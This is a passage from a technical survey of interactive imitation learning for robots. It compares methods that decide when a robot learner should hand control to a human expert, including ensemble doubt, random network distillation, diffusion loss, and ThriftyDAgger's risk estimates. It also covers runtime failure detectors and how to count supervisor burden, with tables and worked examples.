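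They then removed parts of the method and tested the resulting learners in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, on maps not used in training. Each version had 2,000 steps of expert involvement.

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full AIM | 0.82 |
| Without temporal-difference learning | 0.57 |
| With +1 and −1 used as rewards instead of target values | 0.61 |

The full method came close to matching the expert's own success rate of 0.84. Without temporal-difference learning, AIM did much worse with the same disagreement labels, and no better than the rival gates on the same benchmark. Its advantage in this test therefore depended on spreading the scores to states where the expert had not acted.

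### Whether people intervene when actions differ

Cai and colleagues tested AIM without human participants, although they present it as a way to learn when a human would step in. The expert was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. In the first two runs, it intervened whenever f was 1, so AIM learned to reproduce a rule that was already built into its loss.

Real people seem to use a different rule. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that their participants tended to step in when the robot had stopped making progress, rather than when a single action was poor. They compared three models for predicting interventions on held-out data, using precision (the share of predicted interventions that happened) and recall (the share of actual interventions that the model predicted).

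| When the model predicts an intervention | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| At random, at the observed rate | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| When the robot's current action is poor | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| When recent progress is low | 0.18 | 0.61 |

This is only indirect evidence against AIM, because the second model scores an action by its estimated value rather than its distance from the human's action. The progress model is also inaccurate, since more than four in five of the interventions it predicted did not happen. Participants were also meant to intervene when the robot was failing or making too little progress, and if they were told to do so, that instruction would favour the progress model.

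These results do not undermine AIM's success rates in simulation, because a gate can collect useful data without copying human timing. Human error is a more practical problem. By the study's estimate, people's actions during interventions led to paths about 3.2 times as long as the best available, compared with 1.9 times for their ordinary demonstrations. AIM would label a competent learner's action as wrong whenever it differed enough from a clumsy correction. It would also delay the return of control, because the learner has to match the human's action before it can resume.

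### Methods from 2026

*AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) predicts disagreement by looking up what the expert did in similar situations. Its two-armed robot plans a short sequence of movements at a time. Before the robot carries out a sequence, the program searches the training recordings for moments that look similar from every camera, then measures how far the planned movements are from the recorded ones. It averages the distances to the closest matches for each arm and uses the larger average. The operator takes over if the distance stays too high, or the visual match too poor, for several checks in a row. The program has separate thresholds for returning control to the robot, and it calibrates both sets on successful demonstrations kept out of training.

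Since only the closest matches count, a grasp from the left need not trigger a request if the recordings include grasps from both sides. While the robot is in control, Tang and Zhi also restrict the search to the current phase of the task, because two moments can look alike but need different movements. But the distance limit is the same for reaching and grasping, so Menda and colleagues' objection still applies. Tang and Zhi used the method on nine real-world tasks, including some with towels and fabric bags.

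*TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses disagreement only after the expert has taken over. The robot requests help when the features inside its model are unfamiliar, and the program then compares the expert's first few actions with those the learner would have taken. If they agree, the request probably came too early, so the program raises the threshold for later attempts. If the expert starts by reversing the robot's last movement, the request came too late, and the program lowers the threshold. A disagreement without a clear reversal isn't treated as a mistake and leaves the threshold unchanged. The comparison needs no extra queries because the expert is already in control.

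*Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) bases requests on task progress instead of disagreement. A general-purpose model estimates from camera images and a written instruction how much of the task the robot has completed, and the robot requests help when that estimate drops sharply or stops rising. The gate does not depend on the learner's actions, so it can stay the same each time the learner retrains, whereas SafeDAgger has to retrain its safety policy after every round. The gate also more closely matches how the participants in Teegavarapu and colleagues' study behaved. However, it can detect a stall only after the robot has spent some time without making progress, while a gate based on disagreement can call the expert before the robot makes the wrong move.

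## Requests triggered by unfamiliar situations

A system can also request help when the learner's state is unlike those in its training data, where an imitation learner's errors tend to grow. The system can estimate this novelty without knowing what the expert would do, so the expert can be absent until a request arrives. A common method is to train several networks and check whether they agree.

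### Agreement among several networks

Suppose a designer trains three networks on the same recording of an expert's driving, each from different random starting weights. Training moves all three towards the expert's steering angle in every recorded state, so they agree in those states and in similar ones. In states very different from these, each network's output depends largely on its starting weights rather than on the training data.

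On a familiar stretch of road, the three networks might steer at 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12. The mean is 0.11, and the variance is

(0.01² + 0² + 0.01²) / 3 ≈ 0.00007.

At an unfamiliar junction they might steer at −0.20, 0.10 and 0.40. The mean is 0.10, almost the same as before, but the variance is

(0.30² + 0² + 0.30²) / 3 = 0.06,

about 900 times as large. A gate with a threshold of 0.01 would call the expert only at the junction.

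Such a group of networks is called an ensemble. Menda and colleagues call the variance of its actions the learner's doubt. They use the ensemble to approximate a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose predictions become more uncertain farther from the data, because exact Gaussian processes need a lot of computation for large datasets with many inputs. When they fitted a wavy curve to eight points, the uncertainty of a ten-network ensemble looked much like that of a Gaussian process. The computation needed to train and run an ensemble grows in proportion to the number of networks.

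Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units, usually only during training. *DropoutDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2017) leaves it on while the learner acts and runs the same network several times on each observation, with different units off each time. This avoids training several networks. The learner acts only if enough of the resulting actions are close to the expert's. In one experiment, at least 60% had to be within 0.3 of the expert's.

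In one test task, HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner scores by distance covered. In the other, a simulated car had to leave a room using a noisy range sensor. The learner and expert together scored about as well as the expert alone on both tasks. The learner improved about as fast as under DAgger on HalfCheetah, and faster than under any other method on the car task. Dropout saves training time, but the network still has to run many times at each step. This rule also compares every action with the expert's, so the expert must be present throughout.

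### EnsembleDAgger

EnsembleDAgger sets two conditions. If ā is the average of the networks' actions and σ² their variance, the learner acts only if

σ² ≤ χ and ‖ā − π*(s)‖² ≤ τ,

where χ and τ are fixed thresholds. The condition on variance is the doubt rule, and the condition on distance from the expert's action is the discrepancy rule. Ideally, the permitted discrepancy would shrink gradually as doubt rises, but Menda and colleagues chose two fixed limits because they are easier to interpret.

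The full method needs the expert at every step, either to drive or to supply an action for comparison. Only the doubt rule can run while the expert is absent, so how well that rule performs on its own matters most for a robot-gated system.

Menda and colleagues tested the two rules separately on the simulated pendulum, using ten networks. They adjusted the thresholds so that both rules let the learner act in an equally large part of the state space. The doubt rule concentrated this area around states the expert had already labelled, whereas the discrepancy rule scattered it in patches. Under the doubt rule, the learner moved the pendulum to the edge of the familiar region, where the expert took over. The new labels therefore extended the region a little at a time, and the learner could eventually balance the pendulum from many more starting positions.

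In a second version, Menda and colleagues kept the thresholds fixed for six rounds of training and repeated the experiment 30 times. With the doubt rule, the pendulum never reached a state from which the expert could not recover. With the discrepancy rule, it reached such states under both settings, and the stricter setting reduced these failures only by slowing learning.

HalfCheetah has no clear equivalent of a crash, so Menda and colleagues measured safety by the joint score of learner and expert during training. They tried five thresholds for each rule, with an ensemble of five networks. For the same loss of joint score, the doubt rule produced a better learner than the other rule. Using both rules preserved more of the joint score than using either alone, but improved the learner only slightly, and at only one of the five settings.

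### Whether unfamiliar states are riskier

The doubt rule uses unfamiliarity as a proxy for danger. Menda and colleagues justify this by assuming that experts keep a margin of safety. If a driver stays well away from walls, the recording contains few states near walls, and the networks' predictions will differ there. The assumption fails at bottlenecks, where the expert has to pass close to danger to finish the task, so the risky states are also familiar. Doubt can also be low when a familiar state is difficult, or when all the networks predict the same wrong action.

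Kelly and colleagues tested whether doubt predicts accidents. The learner in HG-DAgger was an ensemble, and they recorded its doubt each time the human took over. They set a threshold at the average of the last quarter of these values, because the learner at those takeovers was closest to the final one. The human decided every handover, and they used the threshold only to evaluate the finished policy.

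They then started the policy in simulated road positions on either side of the threshold, with similar ranges of speed and heading.

| Starting state | Collisions per km | Road departures per km | Average length of a departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt below the threshold | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.6 s |
| Doubt above the threshold | 7.5 | 12.1 | 3.7 s |

Collisions were about 12 times as frequent from the high-doubt starts, and road departures were about 20 times as frequent. This is good evidence that doubt was related to risk on this road, although some of the high-doubt starts may have been hard for any driver. Starts could be up to 6 metres either side of the centre line, but the two lanes together were 6 metres wide, so some starts may already have been off the road.

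Kelly and colleagues also mapped the doubt of the policy from the real car for 40 random obstacle arrangements. The learned threshold was close to the best value for separating open road from obstacles and off-road areas. Raising it by a fairly small factor made dangerous areas count as safe.

### Measuring novelty from the state alone

Ensemble variance measures novelty by how much the ensemble's members disagree about which action to take. A program can instead compare the state directly with the training data, as Chernova and Veloso's car did in 2009. According to Kelly and colleagues, the car requested help when the distance from its state to the nearest training example exceeded three times the average distance between a training example and its nearest neighbour.

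Nearest-neighbour distance can mislead, because a few unusual examples that lie close together make their surroundings look familiar. *On and Off-Policy Deep Imitation Learning for Robotics* (Laskey, 2018) describes and tests SHIV, which instead uses a one-class support vector machine to fit a boundary around most of the training states, leaving out roughly the most unusual tenth. A second boundary encloses training states where the policy still gets the expert's action wrong. SHIV requests a label for any state outside the first boundary or inside the second, so some familiar states can also trigger requests.

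In a driving simulator with almost 28,000 image features, SHIV needed 71% fewer labels than DAgger to drive about as well as the expert program. In a simulated task where a human taught the learner to grasp an object among clutter, it needed 64% fewer. But SHIV only requests labels, and the learner stays in control even in states that SHIV marks as risky, so the method does not prevent crashes.

Laskey argues that agreement among models is unreliable in unfamiliar situations because every model learned from the old data. On 50 driving tracks, a committee of three classifiers missed a larger share of risky states than SHIV did. But the committee was a weak form of ensemble because its classifiers were linear and each trained on an overlapping 80% of the data, which made them less able to disagree than separately trained neural networks.

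The width of SHIV's boundary is hard to set. Moderate settings led to about six crashes and required between 1,500 and 1,900 labels, while a much wider boundary required only 521 labels but led to 13 crashes. Refitting time also grows with the number of examples, roughly as the square in practice and as the cube in the worst case.

Random network distillation replaces the boundary with two small neural networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other is trained to reproduce the first network's outputs, but only on the training states. The squared difference between their outputs therefore measures how unfamiliar a state is. *Efficient Active Imitation Learning with Random Network Distillation* (Biré, Kobanda and colleagues, 2024) presents RND-DAgger, which calls the expert when this difference exceeds twice its average on the training data. The expert keeps control until the difference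 has stayed below the threshold for a set number of consecutive steps.

The method needs only one policy, and its extra networks had at most two hidden layers of 128 units. Biré and colleagues compared it with the full, two-condition version of EnsembleDAgger on three simulated tasks, using programs as the experts.

| Task and measure | Result: RND-DAgger / EnsembleDAgger | Expert takeovers | Expert minutes |
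|---|---|---|---|
| Car racing, share of laps completed | 0.944 / 0.952 | 368 / 2,785 | 27.8 / 52.3 |
| HalfCheetah, total reward | 2,490 / 2,489 | 708 / 1,452 | 6.6 / 11.8 |
| Maze, share of goals reached | 0.717 / 0.626 | 1,214 / 2,871 | 27.0 / 85.7 |

The table overstates the advantage of the novelty signal. EnsembleDAgger's minutes include every step at which the expert supplied an action only for comparison, which the doubt rule alone would not need. Much of the difference in takeovers came from RND-DAgger's rule for returning control. Without that rule, RND-DAgger had 1,985 takeovers on HalfCheetah, more than EnsembleDAgger. When Biré and colleagues added the rule to EnsembleDAgger, its takeovers on HalfCheetah fell to 315 and its success in the maze rose to 0.707.

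Biré and colleagues also ran the racing task with a human expert and compared RND-DAgger with HG-DAgger. The policies performed about equally well after a similar number of demonstrations, but RND-DAgger took much less of the expert's time, because nobody had to watch between requests and the game could run faster than normal. A real car could not be sped up in this way. The learners in these tests also received about 20 to 140 numbers as input rather than camera images. Biré and colleagues expect more trouble with images, where an irrelevant but constantly changing background could keep looking new.

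### Tasks with several correct actions

Ensemble variance can be high in a familiar state if the expert has shown more than one way to do the task. If some demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, one network may choose left and another right. Both actions would work, but the high variance would wrongly suggest that the state is unfamiliar.

Lee, Kang and Kuo (2024), in *Diff-DAgger*, avoid this by using the training loss of a diffusion policy. A diffusion policy produces a sequence of movements by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. To train one, a program adds noise to the expert's movements and penalises the network for errors in undoing it. Diff-DAgger applies the same test while the robot works:

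1. The policy proposes a sequence of movements for the current observation.
2. The program adds many different samples of noise to that proposal and averages the network's errors in undoing them.
3. If the average exceeds a high quantile of the losses on the training data, usually the 99th percentile, the program counts a violation.
4. After one or two violations in a row, depending on the task, the robot calls the expert, who finishes the task.

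If the demonstrations include both routes, the network can undo noise added to either, so both should have a low loss. In an unfamiliar state, the network has not learned to undo noise for any route.

To check whether requests predicted failure, Lee and colleagues ran partly trained policies 100 times on each of several simulated tasks. In one task, the robot had to push a T-shaped block into position. When all the demonstrations came from one expert program, a five-policy ensemble signalled a request in every failed run, but also in 89% of successful runs. Diff-DAgger signalled a request in 83% of failed runs and 8% of successful ones.

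In another version, two programs gave demonstrations, one turning the block clockwise and the other anticlockwise. The ensemble then requested help in only 29% of failures, while Diff-DAgger requested it in all failures but also in 48% of successes. Lee and colleagues suggest that the two strategies raised the ensemble's variance throughout the training data, which raised the threshold, so unfamiliar states no longer stood out. The quantile and the number of consecutive violations also differed between the two versions, which may explain part of the change.

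After training on the same number of demonstrations, Diff-DAgger's policy plugged in a simulated charger using camera images in 84% of attempts, compared with 49% for plain behaviour cloning and 37% for the ensemble method. A gate that relies on a poor signal can therefore collect less useful data than having no gate. On a real arm that loaded bread into a toaster, Diff-DAgger succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts and behaviour cloning in 16.

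The method also needed much less computation than an ensemble of five diffusion policies. On the pushing task, training was 5.1 times faster, setting the threshold was 48 times faster, and producing each action with its uncertainty estimate was 3.8 times faster. A complete update took 0.54 hours, while the ensemble took 7.8 times as long.

### Signals for large robot models

Ensembles are even less attractive for vision-language-action models, because each extra member is another large model to train and run. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) nevertheless uses an ensemble of at least two. Its models generate actions by flow matching, a method related to diffusion in which the network outputs a velocity that moves random noise step by step towards an action. The paper's score, called velocity-field disagreement, measures how much two models' velocities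 differ at each point along the path one of them follows.

Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, get similar results from a single model. They take the numbers that the model computes internally for each observation, called its features, and measure how well the training observations cover that point. The similarity k between two observations is 1 if their features are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. With just one training observation, the uncertainty score is

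u = 1 − k² / (1 + λ),

where λ is a small constant. If λ = 0.001, a similarity of 0.99 gives a score of about 0.02, and a similarity of 0.5 gives 0.75. With many training observations, a matrix version of the formula takes account of how much they overlap. The robot model itself needs no retraining, although the program has to recompute the features and refit the score whenever the model changes.

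The main tests used SmolVLA, a vision-language-action model, on ten simulated household tasks. Each signal ranked 500 starting situations by uncertainty, and a stronger policy, standing in for a human, took over the most uncertain ones. The referral score below is 0 if the ranking is no better than random and 1 if it is the best possible in hindsight. Keller and colleagues tried their measure on features from two parts of the model.

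| Signal | Policies needed | Computing time for 500 situations | Referral score, all tasks together | Referral score within each task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity-field disagreement | 2 | 38.8 min | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Coverage of vision-language features | 1 | 0.8 min | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Coverage of action features | 1 | 8.9 min | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| Number of demonstrations of the task | none | negligible | 0.52 | 0 |

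The single-model scores matched the ensemble with a fraction of the computation. They were also useful for choosing new demonstrations. After 75 requests, the policy succeeded in 65.7% of attempts with vision-language features, 61.9% with velocity-field disagreement and 54.7% with random requests. Each method had only three training runs, so the difference between the two uncertainty signals is not conclusive.

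The main referral test was easy, as the last row of the table shows. Counting the demonstrations of each task worked as well as any of the signals, so the signals mostly identified tasks that the robot had barely practised. A gate also has to recognise which situations within a task need help, and every signal was weak at this, partly because of chance. In the later of the two policies tested, about 44% of the variation in success was between repeated runs from the same starting situation, which no score based on that situation could predict.

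Keller and colleagues therefore also made situations unfamiliar deliberately, for example by changing the camera image or rewording the instruction. Their scores detected most of these changes at least as well as the ensemble did. By scoring each camera, the instruction and the robot's joint positions separately, the program could also identify which input was unfamiliar. This could help an operator decide where to look, but an unfamiliar input is not necessarily a problem, since a robot may still follow a reworded instruction.

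Several other signals from 2025 and 2026 also avoid training a second large model:

- *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) makes small changes inside one trained model and measures how much its actions then disagree. This needs no extra training, but the program has to compute several versions of each action.
- *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* (2026) uses the curvature of the path from noise to action. The path is almost straight when the next action is clear. The model computes this path anyway, so the signal costs almost nothing.
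- *INSIGHT* (2025) covers models that write out their movements as a series of tokens, as a language model writes text, and bases requests on the uncertainty of those tokens. In Keller and colleagues' tests, token uncertainty ranked situations no better than chance, but SmolVLA does not produce its movements as tokens.
- *Act, Think or Abstain* (2026) looks for novelty in the part of the model that processes images and language. The robot acts at once in familiar situations, reasons further in partly unfamiliar ones, and stops only when the situation is too far from its training data.

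## Requests triggered by predicted failure

To thread a ring over an upright peg, a robot has to grasp the ring and then lower it over the peg without catching the edge. Every demonstration includes both movements, so the states around them are familiar and a gate based on novelty is unlikely to call the expert, even though the robot often fails there. In *ThriftyDAgger*, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated arm on 45 demonstrations of this task using behaviour cloning, and it succeeded in only 24 of 100 attempts.

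A robot has little margin for error at bottlenecks, such as when it brings a fork close to someone's mouth or puts an object on a crowded shelf. Neither the novelty of a state nor disagreement with the expert measures that margin. ThriftyDAgger also estimates how likely the robot is to fail from its current state.

### Estimating the chance of success

The estimate is a value function, Q(s, a), with a reward only for reaching the goal. It therefore gives the discounted probability that the robot will succeed with its own policy, π̂. The risk is

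Risk(s, a) = 1 − Q(s, a).

Hoque and colleagues set the discount factor γ, which weights later rewards, to 0.9999 and allowed at most 175 actions per run, so discounting lowers the value of a success by less than 2%. The risk is therefore close to the probability of failure.

For each recorded step from s to s′, training moves Q(s, a) towards a target y:

y = 1 if s is a goal state, and y = γ Q(s′, π̂(s′)) otherwise.

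The loss is ½ (Q(s, a) − y)². The target y uses the action the learner would take in s′, even if the human was in control. Otherwise, a rescue by the human would make the state before it look safe.

The program trains Q on steps from both the human and the robot. Most of the human's steps lead to success, so the robot has to supply the failures. To collect them in the ring task, the robot made ten test runs without help every 2,000 steps. Training also needs a signal that marks goal states. A simulator can check whether the ring is on the peg, but on a real robot a person or another program has to check. Nobody has to label failures, because a failed run is one that never reaches a goal state.

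Suppose the robot approaches the peg with the ring tilted. The ring catches on the edge and then wedges against the side, where the robot can never free it. Q starts at 0 for the wedged state and at 0.9 for the approach and the catch. For simplicity, γ is 1 and each update moves an estimate halfway to its target. If the program goes through the recording repeatedly, each time in order from the approach, the risk changes as follows.

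| | Risk while approaching | Risk once caught | Risk once wedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| After one pass | 0.10 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| After two passes | 0.33 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| After three passes | 0.55 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

With a threshold of 0.3, the robot after one pass would request help only when the ring had already caught. After two passes, it would request help during the approach, while the human could still straighten the ring. If other runs from the same approach succeed, the approach's estimated risk falls again and settles near the share of runs that fail.

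AIM, the method of Cai and colleagues, spreads its scores backwards much as ThriftyDAgger does, but starts from disagreement with the expert rather than success at the task. In ThriftyDAgger, a large departure from the expert's action in open space therefore does not raise the risk if the robot still reaches the goal.

### Why either novelty or risk can trigger a request

ThriftyDAgger requests help if

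Novelty(s) > δ or Risk(s, π̂(s)) > β,

where δ and β are thresholds that depend on how often the human is willing to step in. Novelty is the variance among the actions of five policies, much as in EnsembleDAgger, averaged over the components of the action.

A learner that requested help only in novel states would miss familiar bottlenecks, so requests also depend on estimated risk. The network that estimates risk has trained only on states that the human or the robot visited, so its output is unreliable in unfamiliar states and could be low even when the risk is high. But unfamiliar states trigger requests through their novelty, so the risk estimate affects the decision only in familiar states, where it has data to support it.

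By the same logic, the robot takes back control only when its estimated risk is low and its action is close to the human's. The second condition tests whether the robot is back in familiar states, where a low risk estimate can be trusted.

In the ring task, the program marked states as risky when, for example, the ring was wedged against the side of the peg. Removing either of the two triggers reduced the trained robot's unaided successes from 73 to 49 in 100 attempts.

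*Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning* (Liu, Dass et al., 2023) used ThriftyDAgger for comparison and found that the estimated chance of success tended to rise as the robot progressed through a task. A fixed threshold therefore caused needless requests near the start and missed failures near the end. Some of this rise is correct, since a robot that has already grasped the ring has one difficult step left instead of two. But a high chance of failing eventually is not a good reason to call a person now if the next difficult step is still some way off.

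Liu and colleagues also object that the robot has to fail during training to provide data for the risk estimate. Such failures may be acceptable with a simulated ring, but not with a robot that could damage itself or its surroundings.

### Learning from interventions instead of failures

Liu and colleagues use past interventions in place of actual failures. Just before a takeover, a person thought something was going wrong, so the states from that moment can serve as examples of impending failure even though the person prevented it.

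Their monitor works as follows.

1. A network compresses the camera images and the robot's own position readings into a list of features.
2. A second network predicts how the features will change after each action. By alternating this network with the policy, the program simulates 200 possible futures, each ten steps long.
3. The program requests help if the predicted features are on average too far from those in the human demonstrations.
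4. Otherwise, a classifier estimates how likely the predicted states are to be ones that would have preceded a takeover. The program requests help if this probability is too high for 5 of the last 10 states.

The learner asks the human to start watching, and the human decides whether to take over. Someone has to watch throughout the first round, because the classifier needs interventions to learn from. It distinguishes three classes of state: normal operation, the moments before a takeover, and the intervention itself. Liu and colleagues found that separating the last two made the classifier more accurate.

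Liu and colleagues tested the monitor as a trigger for real human help over three rounds of practice and retraining. They kept the number of interventions about the same for ThriftyDAgger. In a separate test, a person watched the robot continuously and intervened at will, and the researchers then ran each monitor on the recordings. The overlap below is the number of steps that both the person and the monitor marked as failing, divided by the number that at least one of them marked.

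| Task | Success with human help in round 3: Liu and colleagues / ThriftyDAgger | Overlap with the person's judgement: Liu and colleagues / ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|
| Nut assembly (simulated) | 100.0% / 88.1% | 0.28 / 0.15 |
| Threading (simulated) | 98.7% / 77.5% | 0.32 / 0.04 |
| Packing coffee pods (real) | 92.5% / 57.5% | 0.21 / 0.09 |
| Gear assembly (real) | 82.9% / 70.0% | 0.26 / 0.20 |

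The monitor helped the human and robot succeed more often, although it had the benefit of a fully supervised first round. Its overlap with human judgement was low, at less than a third on every task. Some of the mismatch may be useful early warnings, since the monitor predicts failures and a person may wait for visible trouble. The overlap figure does not distinguish these warnings from false alarms or show how often the monitor missed failures.

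The overlap test also favours a monitor trained on human interventions over one trained on task success. Only one person took part in each task, so the monitor may have learned that person's habits. The tasks were slow, and mistakes were fairly easy to correct by remote control. A monitor for a fast-moving robot would have to give the human more time to respond.

### Detectors tested only as alarms

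Researchers have tested most other failure detectors without a human takeover. They let the robot succeed or fail by itself, then measure the share of failures detected, the share of successful runs with a false alarm, and the time of the first alarm. These tests cannot show whether a person who responded to the alarm could have prevented the failure.

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) describes Sentinel, which combines two detectors. The first detects erratic plans. Many robot policies plan a sequence of movements, carry out the first part and then plan again, so consecutive plans overlap in time. If the robot first plans to pass an obstacle on the left and then on the right, the overlapping parts conflict. The detector samples many versions of each plan, measures the statistical distance between the overlapping parts, and adds up these distances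 over the run.

A robot can act consistently and still fail, for example by putting an object in the wrong place. To catch such failures, Sentinel's second detector uses a vision-language model, a general-purpose model that interprets images and text. It takes a description of the task, the video so far, the elapsed time and the time limit, and outputs whether the robot is failing. One such model took 14 seconds on average to respond, so it is suitable only for failures that don't need to be caught immediately.

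In simulated tasks where most failures were of this consistent kind, the first detector caught 44% of them and the two together caught 93%, but adding the second raised the false-alarm rate by 7 percentage points. When a real robot had to push a chair into place, Sentinel raised an alarm in all ten failed runs and in one of ten successful runs. The alarms came after 9.6 seconds on average. Agia and colleagues designed Sentinel to detect failures as they happen rather than to predict them.

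Novelty detectors compare camera images with those from successful runs. In one test, which changed the size of a box that two robots had to close, the detectors raised an alarm in every run, including the 41% that succeeded. Unfamiliarity was therefore a poor predictor of failure.

#### Detectors that need no failure data

Sentinel sets the threshold of its first detector from successful runs, using a statistical method called conformal prediction. The designer chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate, such as 5%, and the method finds a threshold that should keep false alarms within that rate in new successful runs. The guarantee holds only if the new runs come from the same conditions as the earlier ones, and it does not limit the number of missed failures.

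*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FAIL-Detect, which uses the same approach with a threshold that changes during the task. The paper compares several scores, each based on the robot's observations, its planned actions or both. The most consistent score uses a network that learns to turn observations from successful demonstrations into standard random noise. The score is the sum of the squares of the network's output values, which tend to be too large for such noise when the observation is unfamiliar.

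FAIL-Detect reached an average balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots, using the best score for each setting. Balanced accuracy averages the share of failures detected and the share of successes without a false alarm, so guessing gives 50%. Xu and colleagues picked the best score after seeing the results, so a designer who had to choose one in advance could expect somewhat lower accuracy.

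False alarms became a serious problem when conditions changed. In one test, two robot arms had to fold a towel that started out crumpled, with an unfamiliar spatula beside it. Most detectors did worse in such tests when their thresholds were set from ordinary runs, and some raised an alarm in nearly every successful run. Setting the thresholds from successful runs in the new conditions helped, but somebody has to collect those runs first. Xu and colleagues suggest that some of the alarms may have been reasonable, because the robot often moved slowly or jerkily even when it succeeded.

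FAIL-Detect's alarms usually came before an average successful run would have ended, while Sentinel's check for erratic plans usually raised its alarm only after that point. Sentinel's check also took 1.45 seconds of computation per step, compared with 0.04 seconds or less for FAIL-Detect's main score.

In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) explain why adding up scores over a whole run delays the alarm. A failed run usually continues until the time limit, so its total can cross the threshold simply because the run is long. Their detector, FIPER, adds up scores only over a short, recent period.

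FIPER raises an alarm only if two signals both exceed their thresholds. The first is the novelty of the policy's internal features, measured by random network distillation, which RND-DAgger also uses. The second is how widely plans scatter when many are sampled for the same observation. FIPER measures this scatter by entropy instead of variance, so two clear alternatives count as less uncertain than plans spread evenly over the range between them.

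Römer and colleagues also tried raising an alarm when either signal was high. The figures below are averages over three simulated and two real tasks. Alarm times are given as fractions of the time limit.

| Rule and threshold | Failures detected | False alarms in successful runs | Average time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals, strict threshold | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Both signals, sensitive threshold | 91% | 35% | 30% |
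| Either signal, sensitive threshold | 100% | 95% | 2% |

Earlier alarms therefore came with many more false ones. Even the strict threshold, set for false-alarm rates of 1% to 10%, produced rates above that range. The tests included changed objects and starting positions, which the statistical guarantee does not cover.

The results for "either signal" don't necessarily count against ThriftyDAgger, which also requests help when either of its signals is high. Its second signal estimates failure itself, and its thresholds limit how often it requests help. A false alarm in ordinary use only interrupts the work, but an unnecessary request during training also gives the learner new expert actions.

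#### Detectors for large robot models

A failure detector for a vision-language-action model should ideally work on tasks for which nobody has recorded successes or failures. *SAFE* (2025) trains a small network on features from the last layer of such a model, using successful and failed runs from several tasks, to produce a failure score at each step. People label each run only as a success or failure, without marking when it went wrong. Computing the score takes less than a millisecond.

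The main test measured how often a failed run received a higher score than a successful one, where guessing would give 50%. In simulation, one version of SAFE averaged 81% on familiar tasks and 78% on new ones. On a real robot arm, with 60 runs of each of 13 tasks, it reached 87% on familiar tasks but only 64% on new ones. The conformal thresholds also transferred poorly to new tasks, where false alarms exceeded the chosen rate in three of five sets of tests.

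In one of the simulators, successful runs ended early and failed runs continued to the time limit, so a detector that only measured elapsed time could have scored perfectly. The SAFE experiments prevented this by comparing runs of the same task at the same length. To judge the timing of the alarms, people watched recordings of failed runs and marked when they would have taken over. SAFE often raised an alarm before that point. In one set of simulated tasks, it predicted 40% of the failures after the first step, when it could only have been reacting to the task or the starting situation. In examples from the real robot, the alarm came after the arm had frozen or the object had slipped from its grip.

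*VLA-FAIL* (2026) predicts failure without needing data from failed runs. It combines how novel the model's last-layer features are with how much its overlapping plans differ, and it adds little computation. It can miss a robot that stops confidently or ignores its instruction, because neither signal necessarily changes in those cases. The paper leaves human takeover to future work.

*ActFovea* (2026) checks whether the camera images match the robot's motion. If they don't, it tries to correct the problem or stops the robot safely, without calling a human. This raised the success rate by 7.0 percentage points when the robot's actions drifted and by 9.8 points when the camera images arrived late. When the camera kept replaying old images, it stopped the robot safely in every trial.

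*RESCUE* (2026) examines whether alarms are worth acting on, using 1,562 runs of vision-language-action models and 128,340 alternative continuations of those runs. Whether a run could still be saved depended on the kind of intervention available. Some monitors that did well on standard measures of detection and timing were still not worth using once the analysis accounted for false alarms, the frequency of failure and the burden of intervening.

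When failures are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false, as FIPER's figures show. If a robot failed in 10 of 100 runs, and the detector caught 91% of failures and raised false alarms in 35% of successful runs, it would raise about 9 correct alarms and 32 false ones. A person who responded to every alarm would find a failing robot less than a quarter of the time.

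## Setting thresholds, keeping to a budget and limiting switches

Every request takes up the expert's time, even a false alarm. The expert has to stop other work, get to the controls and figure out what the robot is doing, then return to the earlier task. The threshold on the request signal therefore determines how much of the expert's time the robot uses, as well as how many failures it catches.

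### The cost of a request

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, define the expert's total time cost, or supervisor burden, as

B = L·C + D.

C is the expected number of switches in a run, counting both takeovers and returns, and D is the expected number of actions the expert takes. L, the latency, is the time one switch takes, measured in actions. If an action takes two seconds and a switch takes ten, L is 5.

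Suppose an expert takes over ten times for two actions each. That makes 20 switches and 20 actions, so the burden is 20L + 20. An expert who takes over twice for ten actions each also takes 20 actions but switches only four times, for a burden of 4L + 20. With L = 5, the burden is 120 units of time for the first expert and 40 for the second.

For ThriftyDAgger, Hoque and colleagues use a different formula, B = C(L + I), where C counts only takeovers, L covers both the takeover and the return, and I is the average number of expert actions per intervention. Ten takeovers of two actions each now give B = 10L + 20, the same total as before because L is twice as large. For the same behaviour, the switch count under the first formula is about double that under the second. Neither formula includes time spent watching the robot, so both would greatly understate the burden of a human-gated system.

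### Fewer and longer interventions

SafeDAgger uses the same test to decide when the expert takes over and when the learner resumes, so control can switch back and forth rapidly. In the example below, the expert takes over when the predicted discrepancy exceeds 0.05. With a stricter rule for returning control, the learner resumes only after the discrepancy falls below 0.02.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
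|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrepancy | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| One threshold | learner | expert | learner | expert | learner | learner | learner | learner |
| Stricter return | learner | expert | expert | expert | expert | expert | expert | learner |

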